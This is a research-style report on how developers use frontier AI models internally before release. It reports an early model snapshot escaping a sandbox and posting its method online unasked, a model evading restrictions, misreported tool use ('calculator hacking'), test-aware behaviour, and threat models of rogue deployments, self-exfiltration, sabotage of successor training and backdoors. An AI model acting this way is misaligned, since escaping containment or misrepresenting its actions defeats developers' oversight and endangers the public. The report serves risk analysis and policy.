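# Internal use of frontier AI models before public release

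## What is internal use of a model, and what is claimed about it?

Internal use of an AI model means that its developer runs it, for work or for testing, while the public has no access to it. This report concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that rank among the most capable at a given date. They can write text and software and, increasingly, operate computers. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use these models internally before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A developer may also never release a model.

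Some AI researchers expect companies to keep more of their models internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. The sample is small, and some participants saw pressures against secrecy: the need to earn money, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

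### The life of one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced on April 7, 2026, contains enough detail to follow a single model through most of its life. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and risks.)

The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models.

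A base model has broad knowledge but needs further training to make a useful assistant. Developers train it on worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. They alternate between training and testing, and save versions of the model, called snapshots, at particular points in training. Snapshots of the same model can behave quite differently. Nearly all the serious incidents that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview involved earlier snapshots, and the company changed the training several times in response. An incident reported for a model may therefore involve a version that no customer used.

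The next stage is staff access. Anthropic had previously let employees use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Because Mythos Preview showed strong early signs of ability, the company added a 24-hour period in which only a small group could use the model while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic staff and tried to induce the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders then approved wider use, and employees got the first early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic called the check coarse. It missed the most concerning behaviour, which was discovered only later, during monitored staff use.

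Testing continues after staff start using a model. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview throughout its later training and gave it to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks in areas such as hacking, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. Some outside pilot users also had early versions, so use before public release was not entirely internal.

Limited release means access only for chosen outside partners, customers or governments. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release six weeks after staff first got it, offering it to organisations that maintain important software and restricting its use to cybersecurity work. General release means access for any paying customer or member of the public. Anthropic decided against it for this model, largely because of the model's hacking skills. The internal period is the time from first staff access to general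 release, so for Mythos Preview it has no end date.

The June 2026 successor has a single set of weights in two configurations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5 has added safeguards and is for general release, while Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners. A developer can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, sell the smaller model, and keep the larger one for internal use. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to do this. Knowing when a model was released is therefore not enough to know what the public received.

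### Agents, sandboxes and safeguards

A model by itself only produces outputs such as text. It becomes an agent when developers add software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line and lets it act over many steps towards a goal. An agent that can run commands to fix a program can also use them to delete files or look for passwords, so developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. Whether this works depends on how well the sandbox is built and configured.

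Safeguards are measures developers take against harmful use or behaviour. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting access. Fable 5, for instance, has classifiers, which are programs that detect topics such as hacking or biology. When the cybersecurity classifiers trigger, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, takes over.

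Developers also make versions with safeguards removed. A "helpful-only" model complies with any request, including a harmful one. Such versions are useful for testing because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. Anthropic's two configurations of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have the same weights, but Anthropic found that they scored very differently on hacking tests. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers kept handing the work over to that model, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. Someone who had tested only the public version would have missed the new model's hacking ability. That ability matters even when safeguards block it, because a user may find a way around them or a thief may take the weights.

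Frontier companies often use these helpful-only models not only for testing but also for their own research and development, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). So the least restricted version of a frontier model is usually one that only its developer can run.

### Internal deployment, internal use and staff use

Most of the literature calls the practice internal deployment. Stix and colleagues wrote the standard definition in April 2025 for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They defined internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization".

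Other definitions differ on who may use the model and when deployment begins. Pistillo (2025) collected several in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Meta's covers models available exclusively to its own personnel, while one by the researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney allows for a few outside experts given access by the company. Pistillo also pointed out that the exclusivity may be temporary or may last for a model's whole life. Kwon and Casper distinguished deployment from development by counting a system as internally deployed only once it is doing useful work in the company.

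The word "exclusively" is contested. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately omits it. Under the paper's definition, a model is internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. This definition suits a paper about disclosure, because a model on public sale can still damage a successor it helps to train. It works badly for studying use before public release, because a model that has been on sale for a year can still count as internally deployed.

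Internal use, as defined at the outset, still requires that the public has no access to the model. It is broader than Apollo's term as most people apply it, because it includes all testing, even of half-finished snapshots that nobody would call deployed. It also continues during a limited release, when the developer and its partners both run the model. Staff use is the part of internal use in which employees do their ordinary work with the model, which is roughly what many sources mean by internal deployment.

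Testing and staff use are worth distinguishing because they go wrong in different ways. In a test for dangerous capabilities, testers deliberately ask the model to do something dangerous, often using a version without safeguards, and rely on a sandbox to contain the result. The main worry is that the sandbox fails. In staff use, the model works on real code with real permissions, and the worry is that it does damage while doing an ordinary task or that an employee misuses it. A good record in one is fairly weak evidence about the other, as the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview showed. Anthropic said the check missed problems partly because it is hard to imitate the long, varied sessions of real work in a short test with few people.

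### When does a dangerous capability "appear"?

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. People often say such a capability "appears" in a model, but they may mean any of four events, which can happen months apart.

They may mean that the model has the ability, which is hard to establish. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) examine what it means to say that a model can do something and what evidence bears on it. A failed test does not prove that an ability is absent. When outside testers measured Mythos Preview's hacking skills, its performance was still improving when it reached their limit on the amount of text it could process, so their scores were a minimum. According to the *International AI Safety Report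 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected. In practice, nobody can pinpoint when a model acquires an ability.

People who say that an internal model can do something may also mean that it has done so in a closed test. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) without human help in major operating systems and web browsers. A demonstration like this is dated and recorded, but it doesn't necessarily change anything outside the laboratory.

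A stronger meaning is that the model has used the capability in an action with real effects. An early version of Mythos Preview did this in a test. A simulated user told it to break out of a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model started on a system with very restricted connections, gained access to the open internet, and sent the message. The message is a borderline case because the model was told to send it. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Those posts had a small but real effect outside the test.

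The last meaning is that someone has come to harm. Exercising a capability often causes no immediate harm. A post on an obscure website may injure nobody, and a stolen copy of a model could do damage long after the theft and far from the company that trained it.

### The claim

Stix and colleagues say that the most capable AI systems exist inside their developer before they exist anywhere else. This is true almost by definition, since a company has to train a model before it can sell it. The exception is that customers can build better scaffolding for a model, or further train one whose weights are free to download, and end up with a more capable system than its developer ever ran.

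The other statement is that the first time any frontier model uses a given dangerous capability in an action with real effects, its own developer is running it and customers do not yet have a model that can do the same. Customers here include partners in a limited release, as well as armed forces and intelligence agencies that did not develop the model themselves.

The claim is about models using their abilities because the other meanings would make it too easy or too hard to assess. Models gain their abilities in training, so a claim that they merely have them before release would be true almost by definition. Developers routinely test models before release, so a claim about closed tests would be nearly as certain to be true. Harm, on the other hand, may come late and be difficult to trace to a particular model.

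METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, made a weaker argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). It argued that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can endanger the public through theft of the weights, misuse by employees, or agents that pursue goals nobody intended. This could be true even if customers were always the first to use each dangerous capability. METR also accepted that testing before release can prevent many harms by outside users, such as cybercrime.

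The empirical claim could easily be false. Customers far outnumber staff and some of them are criminals, which may outweigh the usual reasons for expecting trouble inside the company (weaker safeguards and wider permissions). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. A developer might run a model for months in secure sandboxes, on tasks that don't require its dangerous abilities, and a paying user might then commit the first real break-in with it.

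Dated incidents would support the claim if an unreleased model, run by its own developer, used a dangerous capability on real systems or people before any publicly available model did. The capability must also be one that no publicly available model already had. Otherwise, the incident would be evidence of carelessness inside the company, but not that the capability appeared there first. A high score on a hacking test does not count, nor does an internal accident that required no dangerous capability, such as an agent shutting down the wrong jobs on a company server.

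The clearest evidence against the claim would be a documented attack by customers, or by criminals using a released model, that came before anything comparable inside a developer. A government or military operation using a model that its developer had only ever run in closed tests would also count against it. So would long periods of closely monitored internal use with no such incident, though less strongly. If an outside tester were the first to cause a real effect, the evidence would be mixed, because the capability would have been used before customers had it, but not by the developer.

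The answer may also depend on the capability. A hacking agent can affect a real system within seconds of leaving its sandbox, whereas a model that helps design a pathogen has no comparable effect until a person does laboratory work. Internal use is also less visible than public use. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can report what a released model does, but, as Kwon and Casper observed, internal use becomes known only when a company chooses to disclose it. A lack of known internal incidents is therefore weak evidence against the claim, particularly for developers that publish little.

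## Why might dangerous capabilities be exercised inside the developer first?

The argument has four premises:

1. The developer has the model before anyone else does.
2. The developer gives the model wider access and fewer safeguards than customers will get.
3. The model is already capable enough to do harm at that stage.
4. Harm can follow without any customer.

Several groups developed this argument between January 2025 and April 2026, mainly to call for more oversight of internal models. METR contributed the last premise in January 2025, and Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research set out the first two that April. Two pieces by Acharya and Delaney state the premise about capability most clearly: *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (July 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025), a shorter essay in the online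 magazine AI Frontiers. The most recent full statement of the argument is *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Oscar Delaney co-wrote all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a model could use a dangerous capability inside the company first. Whether it does also depends on how much the company uses the model before release, and for what. Most of the objections are about whether a model that could do this actually would.

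### The premises

Companies have a growing incentive to extend the head start described in the first premise. According to AI Frontiers, a company with a model that speeds up research has little reason to sell it to competitors. But the head start is only over the developer's own customers, and a rival may already sell a model with the same ability. Delaney and colleagues similarly focus on marginal risk, which is what an internal model adds to the danger from publicly available systems. So in practice the argument applies to whichever developer is ahead in a particular ability.

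The most detailed part of the argument is that internal models have more access and weaker safeguards than public ones. Kwon and Casper explained that companies relax safeguards for their own staff because they control the environment and know the users, whereas customers are anonymous. They therefore accept more risk in return for better performance. Companies also give internal models permissions that no customer gets. A model may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other internal AI systems. Some employees can rewrite the instructions that govern the model's behaviour. Delaney and colleagues added that internal models, or the employees using them, can often access safety tests, security controls and model weights. Outsiders know few of the details, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their account was partly speculative.

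Models used inside the developer have wider access in some respects but not all. Customers also give agents powerful permissions on their own systems. A bank's agent, for example, might be able to move the bank's money, which no model at an AI company can do in the course of its work. But only the developer can give a model access to the systems that make and store its AI models. A developer may also monitor its staff's sessions closely, which makes misbehaviour easier to catch, though not necessarily before it has had an effect.

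The premise about capability changes most with time. A model too weak to break into a network can't do that kind of harm, however early staff get it. In July 2025 Acharya and Delaney wrote that internal systems "may" be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. In an essay a month later, they stated without qualification that internal models are the first to develop abilities in areas such as hacking and bioweapon design. Neither piece establishes when a model first uses such an ability outside a test.

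METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provided more direct evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR then assessed whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

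This audit was not fully independent, because any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and companies could redact what they had shared. The finding also concerns only what the agents could "plausibly" have done, which is a weak claim. But METR examined the models themselves, while the earlier papers mostly reasoned from public statements. By early 2026 the premise was at least credible for small-scale harm.

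METR defended the last premise by contrasting AI models with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them because the main risk is to the people who will use them. METR thought AI development was more like research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. The comparison does not show how often AI models would cause harm before customers use them.

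### The routes to harm

These authors describe four main ways in which an internal model could cause harm. Not all of them would make the claim true.

The clearest case is a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, acting inside the company. Acharya and Delaney described three things such a model might do: run rogue copies of itself on company servers, leak itself to the outside, or corrupt the development of later models. It could corrupt later models because models increasingly help to build them. According to Delaney and colleagues, a model could tamper with the training data it generates, the tests for its successor, or the code that runs the training. The damage could build up over time and be difficult to detect.

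AI Frontiers cited two experiments that suggest this kind of corruption is technically feasible. In 2023, researchers manipulated a model's output by inserting as few as 100 "poisoned" examples into its training data. In 2024, others built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. In both cases people corrupted the models, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would do this unprompted.

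Delaney and colleagues analyse this risk by asking whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. A company can argue that its model is safe because it lacks any one of these. A lack of means is the most likely to disappear as models improve. A lack of opportunity depends on access controls and monitoring, which can fail in unforeseen ways. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to rely mostly on a lack of motive in the long run, but this is also hard to establish because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

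Unreleased models could also be stolen. Training a frontier model cost close to $1 billion by 2025, so stealing one could be more attractive than building one. AI Frontiers argued that a foreign rival trying to catch up with the leaders would have to steal a model before its release, since waiting would leave it months behind. RAND, a US research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers, ranging from protection against hobby hackers to protection against the world's most capable attackers. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, Google described its security as in line with the second-lowest level. METR pointed out that switching a model off doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist.

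Delaney and colleagues, however, think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one and may be harder. Theft by outsiders also gives little support to the claim that the developer will be running the model when it first uses a dangerous capability. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and attacked a power grid with it, METR would have been right to warn about possessing powerful models, but the thief, not the developer, would be running the model. A model that escaped the company with its own weights would support the claim, because the escape would itself be a dangerous act and the developer would be running the model when it happened.

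Employees and contractors could also misuse a model. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign government as possible reasons. The model adds to the insider's own skills, and a helpful-only version won't refuse harmful requests. Kwon and Casper noted that an employee could accidentally redirect an internal system towards harmful goals by giving it badly designed instructions. Misuse would support the claim that dangerous capabilities might be exercised inside the developer first if the model did something that no public model could do, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Copying the weights and selling them wouldn't support it, because the theft doesn't use the model's capabilities.

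The remaining route is the company's own use of its models. If models speed up AI research, and a company keeps both the models and the results to itself, it could pull far ahead of its competitors and of governments without anyone outside noticing. Stix and colleagues warn that such runaway progress could concentrate power unseen, and Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern. Kwon and Casper make the related point that accountability matters because a company's private decisions about internal use determine which products the public gets later, and how soon.

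Such acceleration is very likely to start inside developers, since they have the research code, the chips and the unreleased models in one place. But it is also the hardest route to check against dated incidents, because it consists of ordinary research work and no single day's work is the dangerous act.

### Objections

One objection is that staff are few and mostly well-meaning. The company chose them, knows who they are and can dismiss them, while almost anyone with a credit card can become a customer. On this view, the company can reasonably relax safeguards for internal use because most people who would exploit that are outside the company.

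One reply is that a few bad insiders may be enough. Delaney and colleagues argue that even the best vetting can't eliminate the risk, since foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company acknowledged that its security was not sufficient to defend against sophisticated insiders. The more important reply is that a misaligned model doesn't need a malicious user. A well-meaning engineer may ask an AI agent to fix a program, and the agent may break into another system to do it. So the objection is strong for harms that need a determined person, such as making a biological weapon, but weak for harms that an agent can cause by itself.

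Another objection is that people often discover what a model can do only after its release, because its abilities depend partly on its tools and on how people prompt it, and both keep improving. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a newer model write the next reply in real conversations with an older model, and used the results to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release. The predictions were informative when people went on using the models in similar ways. But the researchers warned against assuming that they would hold after a big change in what a model can access or do, because old conversations may never bring out the behaviour that a new tool makes possible. Staff sessions have the same weakness if customers later use the model in ways that staff never tried.

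Developers can reply that they build tools too. They know how they trained the model, they can test it without safeguards, and they have the whole internal period to experiment, while most customers start on the day of release. That makes it less likely that a major ability goes unnoticed, but the claim is still false for any ability that nobody draws out until after general release. For example, if a new way of prompting a model reveals a year after its release that it is good at hacking industrial equipment, customers already have the same model, even if the discoverer works for the developer.

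Another objection is that customers try far more things than staff do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) noted in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas models in public use process billions a day. A model can therefore behave well in a small trial and then do something dangerous after release.

Customers can't use the model until its release, so a behaviour that occurs even once during the internal period occurs at the developer first, no matter how often customers see it afterwards. This can happen even if the developer runs fewer sessions than its customers later do, as long as it runs enough for the behaviour to turn up at all.

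### A hypothetical calculation

Let r be the rate of a behaviour per session, and let n be the number of sessions before release. The chance that one session passes without the behaviour is 1 - r. If the sessions are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them pass without it is (1 - r)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 - (1 - r)^n

Suppose that staff run a hypothetical 100,000 sessions with a new model before release. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions then has a 99.995% chance of appearing at least once, while one that occurs once in a million has only about a 10% chance. The table gives the same calculation for larger numbers of sessions.

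| Rate of the behaviour | 100,000 sessions | 10 million sessions | 1 billion sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Once in 1 million | 9.5% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| Once in 100 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour occurs once every N sessions on average, it takes about 3N sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions, that means about three million sessions.

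OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. The count may include sessions with models that were already on sale, so it is only an upper limit for any one unreleased model, but it suggests that 100,000 sessions is a low figure for a company of that size in 2026. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. With a conservative figure of ten million sessions, the formula implies that the true rate of such problems was probably below one in three million, provided that the monitor missed nothing.

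The rate is harder to estimate than the number of sessions. Williams and colleagues measured it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4, for example, produced disallowed extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies. In 35.2 of every 100,000, it engaged in "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Either would almost certainly show up within 100,000 replies. Although these are fairly ordinary failures, the researchers had predicted a rate of just 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking. At that rate, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 replies would be 16%, but at the measured rate it is 97%. Estimates for a catastrophic behaviour that nobody has yet observed could be much further off.

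The simple formula also treats all sessions alike, which they aren't. Jones and colleagues used a more general form that gives each query its own probability, p₁, p₂ and so on:

1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)...(1 - pₙ)

Research has found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to bring out a dangerous behaviour. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing useful instructions. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Those 300 attempts could carry more risk than 100,000 staff requests to tidy up code.

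Customers are likely to be the first to use capabilities that someone has to draw out on purpose, because customers include attackers. But developers also employ people to attack things, and testing can turn a behaviour that would be very rare in ordinary work into a common one. In a hacking test, the model may try to break into a system in every run, and only the sandbox prevents a real effect. Suppose one sandbox in 5,000 has a faulty setting that connects it to the internet. The rate of real attacks is then one in 5,000, and 10,000 runs give an 86% chance of at least one. The true chance would be somewhat lower, because one wrong setting tends to affect a whole batch of tests, so the runs aren't independent.

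However, Jones and colleagues could often predict rare failures from a much smaller sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. A developer that did this well might fix a dangerous behaviour before anyone inside or outside the company triggered it.

Common behaviours are more likely than rare ones to appear inside the developer first. If a model regularly oversteps its permissions to finish a task, staff will probably encounter this before customers do. But customers will probably be the first to see a behaviour that occurs only once in 100 million sessions, unless testers are deliberately trying to provoke it.

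Privileged access can matter more than how often a behaviour occurs. If a model ever tampers with the training of the next model, it will almost certainly do so inside the developer, however rare the behaviour is, because customers' agents normally have no way to reach that training. A crime that needs a criminal with a particular victim in mind is more likely to happen first outside the developer, since staff might run millions of sessions without one coming close to it.

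## How long do developers use models before the public gets them?

Developers usually have a frontier model for several weeks to several months before its general release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* puts this period at "weeks or months", and AI Frontiers said in August 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company. Few dates are available to check these statements. Of the models in the table below, only Claude Mythos Preview has an exact date for first staff access.

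The length of this period limits how much a developer can do with a model before anyone else can use it. For the claim about dangerous capabilities, the relevant period ends at the limited release, if there is one, because the developer then no longer has exclusive use of the model.

### The dates

| Model | End of training | First staff access | Announcement | Limited release | General release | Interval |
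|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | — | March 14, 2023 | — | March 14, 2023 | 195 to 225 days from end of training to general release |
| o3 (OpenAI) | — | — | December 2024 | — | April 2025 | About 4 months from announcement to general release |
| Gemini models up to August 2025 (Google) | — | — | — | — | — | "Months", according to AI Frontiers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | — | — | February 2026 | — | February 2026 | — |
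| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | — | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Anthropic decided against it | 42 days from staff access to limited release |
| Unnamed long-running model (OpenAI) | — | — | About May 2026 | — | Still internal on July 20, 2026 | At least 2 months, roughly |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | — | — | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Mythos 5) | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) | — |
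| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | — | — | June 26, 2026 | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 days from limited to general release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | — | — | August 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | Planned for the following days | 33 days from announcement to limited release |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | — | — | November 9, 2026 | — | November 9, 2026 | — |

A dash marks a missing date or an interval that nobody can calculate without one.

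OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, between 195 and 225 days later, depending on the day training ended. This is the longest interval in the table, but staff may have started using the model before or after training ended. The interval also ends slightly late, because some members of the public had already used an early version of GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing.

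OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in December 2024 and released it to the public about four months later. Staff must have had some version of o3 before the announcement, so the internal period was longer than four months, but how much longer is unknown.

The unnamed OpenAI model is a similar case. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, OpenAI said it had trained the model to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. In July, only a limited group inside the company could use it.

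OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and made it generally available 13 days later, on July 9. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had already spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the system and fixing them. If that means at least two weeks, OpenAI had a version good enough to test at least 27 days before the public got access.

GPT-6 Astra has the most detailed chronology, although it lacks a date for first staff access. OpenAI revealed the model in a blog post about mathematics, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*. it-daily's *A Look at OpenAI's Next Flagship Model* dates the announcement to August 1 and says that none of the problems in the post had seen progress on its central result for at least a decade. The results came from "an internal version of Astra", so the model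 was already doing original research before most people outside OpenAI had heard of it.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The limited release came two days later. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get the model "over the coming days".

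The same post includes comments from companies that had tried Astra before launch, among them Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the trading firm Jane Street. OpenAI therefore did not have the model to itself for the full 33 days after announcing it. A limited release is often just the first outside access that a company announces.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9. The system card includes examples of staff using Mythos 5 for their work, so they had access before release. On April 7, Anthropic had called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date. If that included unreleased models, Anthropic didn't yet have a version of Mythos 5 stronger than Mythos Preview, and staff could have used one for at most 63 days before release. They may have had weaker snapshots earlier.

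The public can also lose access to a model after its release. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US export-control directive, and it restored access 19 days later, on July 1, according to Bike4Mind's page on *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

The table gives only release dates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 4.6 probably had a period of internal use too, since Anthropic was already giving its staff early snapshots of new models. The largest gap is for Google, where the only figure is "months", which can't be checked without dates.

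### How the answer depends on the starting point

Even for Mythos Preview, the period of internal use before release can be measured in several ways. One is the 42 days from February 24, when Anthropic's staff got wide access, to the limited release on April 7.

A small testing group had the model at least a day earlier, during the 24-hour check before wider staff use. Counting from then gives 43 days or slightly more. Before anyone used it for work, the model also attempted large numbers of practice tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic used an automated system to review several hundred thousand records of these attempts. A model with access to tools can misbehave in training as well as in use. Counting from the first attempt would make the period longer still, but Anthropic's account doesn't include its date.

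The period is shorter if we count from when the model was finished. Staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, while Anthropic was still changing its training. They received the "first early version" on February 24, so the final version must have existed for less than 42 days when partners got access. Staff may have had the final version only a few weeks, or even days, before partners did.

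The choice of end date matters even more. Mythos Preview's internal period has no end date, but the public got a model of about the same strength when Fable 5 came out on June 9, 105 days after staff first had Mythos Preview. For most kinds of work, 105 days may be the best measure of how long the public waited. For hacking, the wait did not end on June 9, because Fable 5 routes such requests to an older, weaker model.

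How to measure the period depends on the question. An estimate of how long a serious accident could have happened inside Anthropic should start from the first time the model ran with access to tools. If the question is whether the developer had a capability before its customers did, the period ends with the first outside user. Mythos Preview had some outside pilot users before April 7, so the 42-day figure overstates how long Anthropic alone used the model.

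### Why the figures are weak

Only one interval in the table starts from a known date of staff access, and it is for an unusual model, Mythos Preview. The model was a bigger jump in ability than most new models, which prompted Anthropic to add a new check, and Anthropic gave the date while describing that check. It was also the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without selling the model to the public. A more ordinary model might have gone from staff to customers in less time, and its developer would have had less reason to publish the date without a new check to explain.

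The other well-documented cases are unusual in the same way. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest level for hacking ability. The unnamed long-running model became known because it solved a famous problem and then misbehaved. Companies probably keep dangerous models internal for longer, since they have more to test and more safeguards to build. An average of the disclosed cases would therefore probably be too high for frontier models in general, though dangerous models matter most for the claim.

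"First staff access" is ambiguous. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "an initial period of restricted deployment" before more OpenAI staff could use Astra models as coding agents. A company that gives staff access in stages like this could truthfully report the start of either stage as the start of staff use, and the two dates could be weeks apart. Researchers comparing two companies would need to know which date each one reported.

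The end of training is not a clear milestone either. It made sense as one for GPT-4, but companies now keep training a model in stages while staff use earlier snapshots. On August 28, six days before Astra's limited release, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra.

The snapshot problem affects the evidence about incidents as well as the dates. If a model misbehaves during internal use and customers receive a corrected version, the misbehaviour still happened at the developer first, but the internal period worked as it should.

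A count of calendar days can also include long stretches when nobody used the model. OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model after the model found ways around restrictions, then restored limited access once it had built new tests and monitoring. OpenAI did not say how much of the two months the pause took up.

### Pressure to release sooner

Competition is the most obvious reason for a short internal period. A finished model earns no money from customers until they can use it, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime.

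In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A press report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked the change to growing pressure on AI companies to deploy models quickly, and noted that OpenAI already faced accusations of lowering its safety standards. Fortune (2025) reported that the new sentence also drew criticism.

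The clause allowed OpenAI to do less before a release, but it isn't evidence that the company did so or that testing became shorter. A company can lower its standards without shortening its testing, by testing for months and then accepting a bad result.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The change came in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

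This argument has some force, because if the most careful company falls behind, less careful ones determine how fast the field moves. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if all of them accept it, none of them pauses. The argument also applies more to pausing training than to delaying release. A company can keep a finished model internal for another month while it trains the next one, and it would lose sales but not necessarily its technical lead.

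Companies can also do more testing in the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the testing of safeguards for that release as more intensive than for any earlier one. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training on a wide range of requests). If 10,000 such chips ran in parallel, the search would take about 70 hours. A short testing period therefore does not prove that the testing was careless, at least for work that computers can do in parallel.

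Some problems still take time to find. Anthropic acknowledged that the 24-hour window for its check on Mythos Preview had encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures. More chips allow more sessions, but they can't easily reproduce weeks of varied work by hundreds of people.

### Slower releases in 2026

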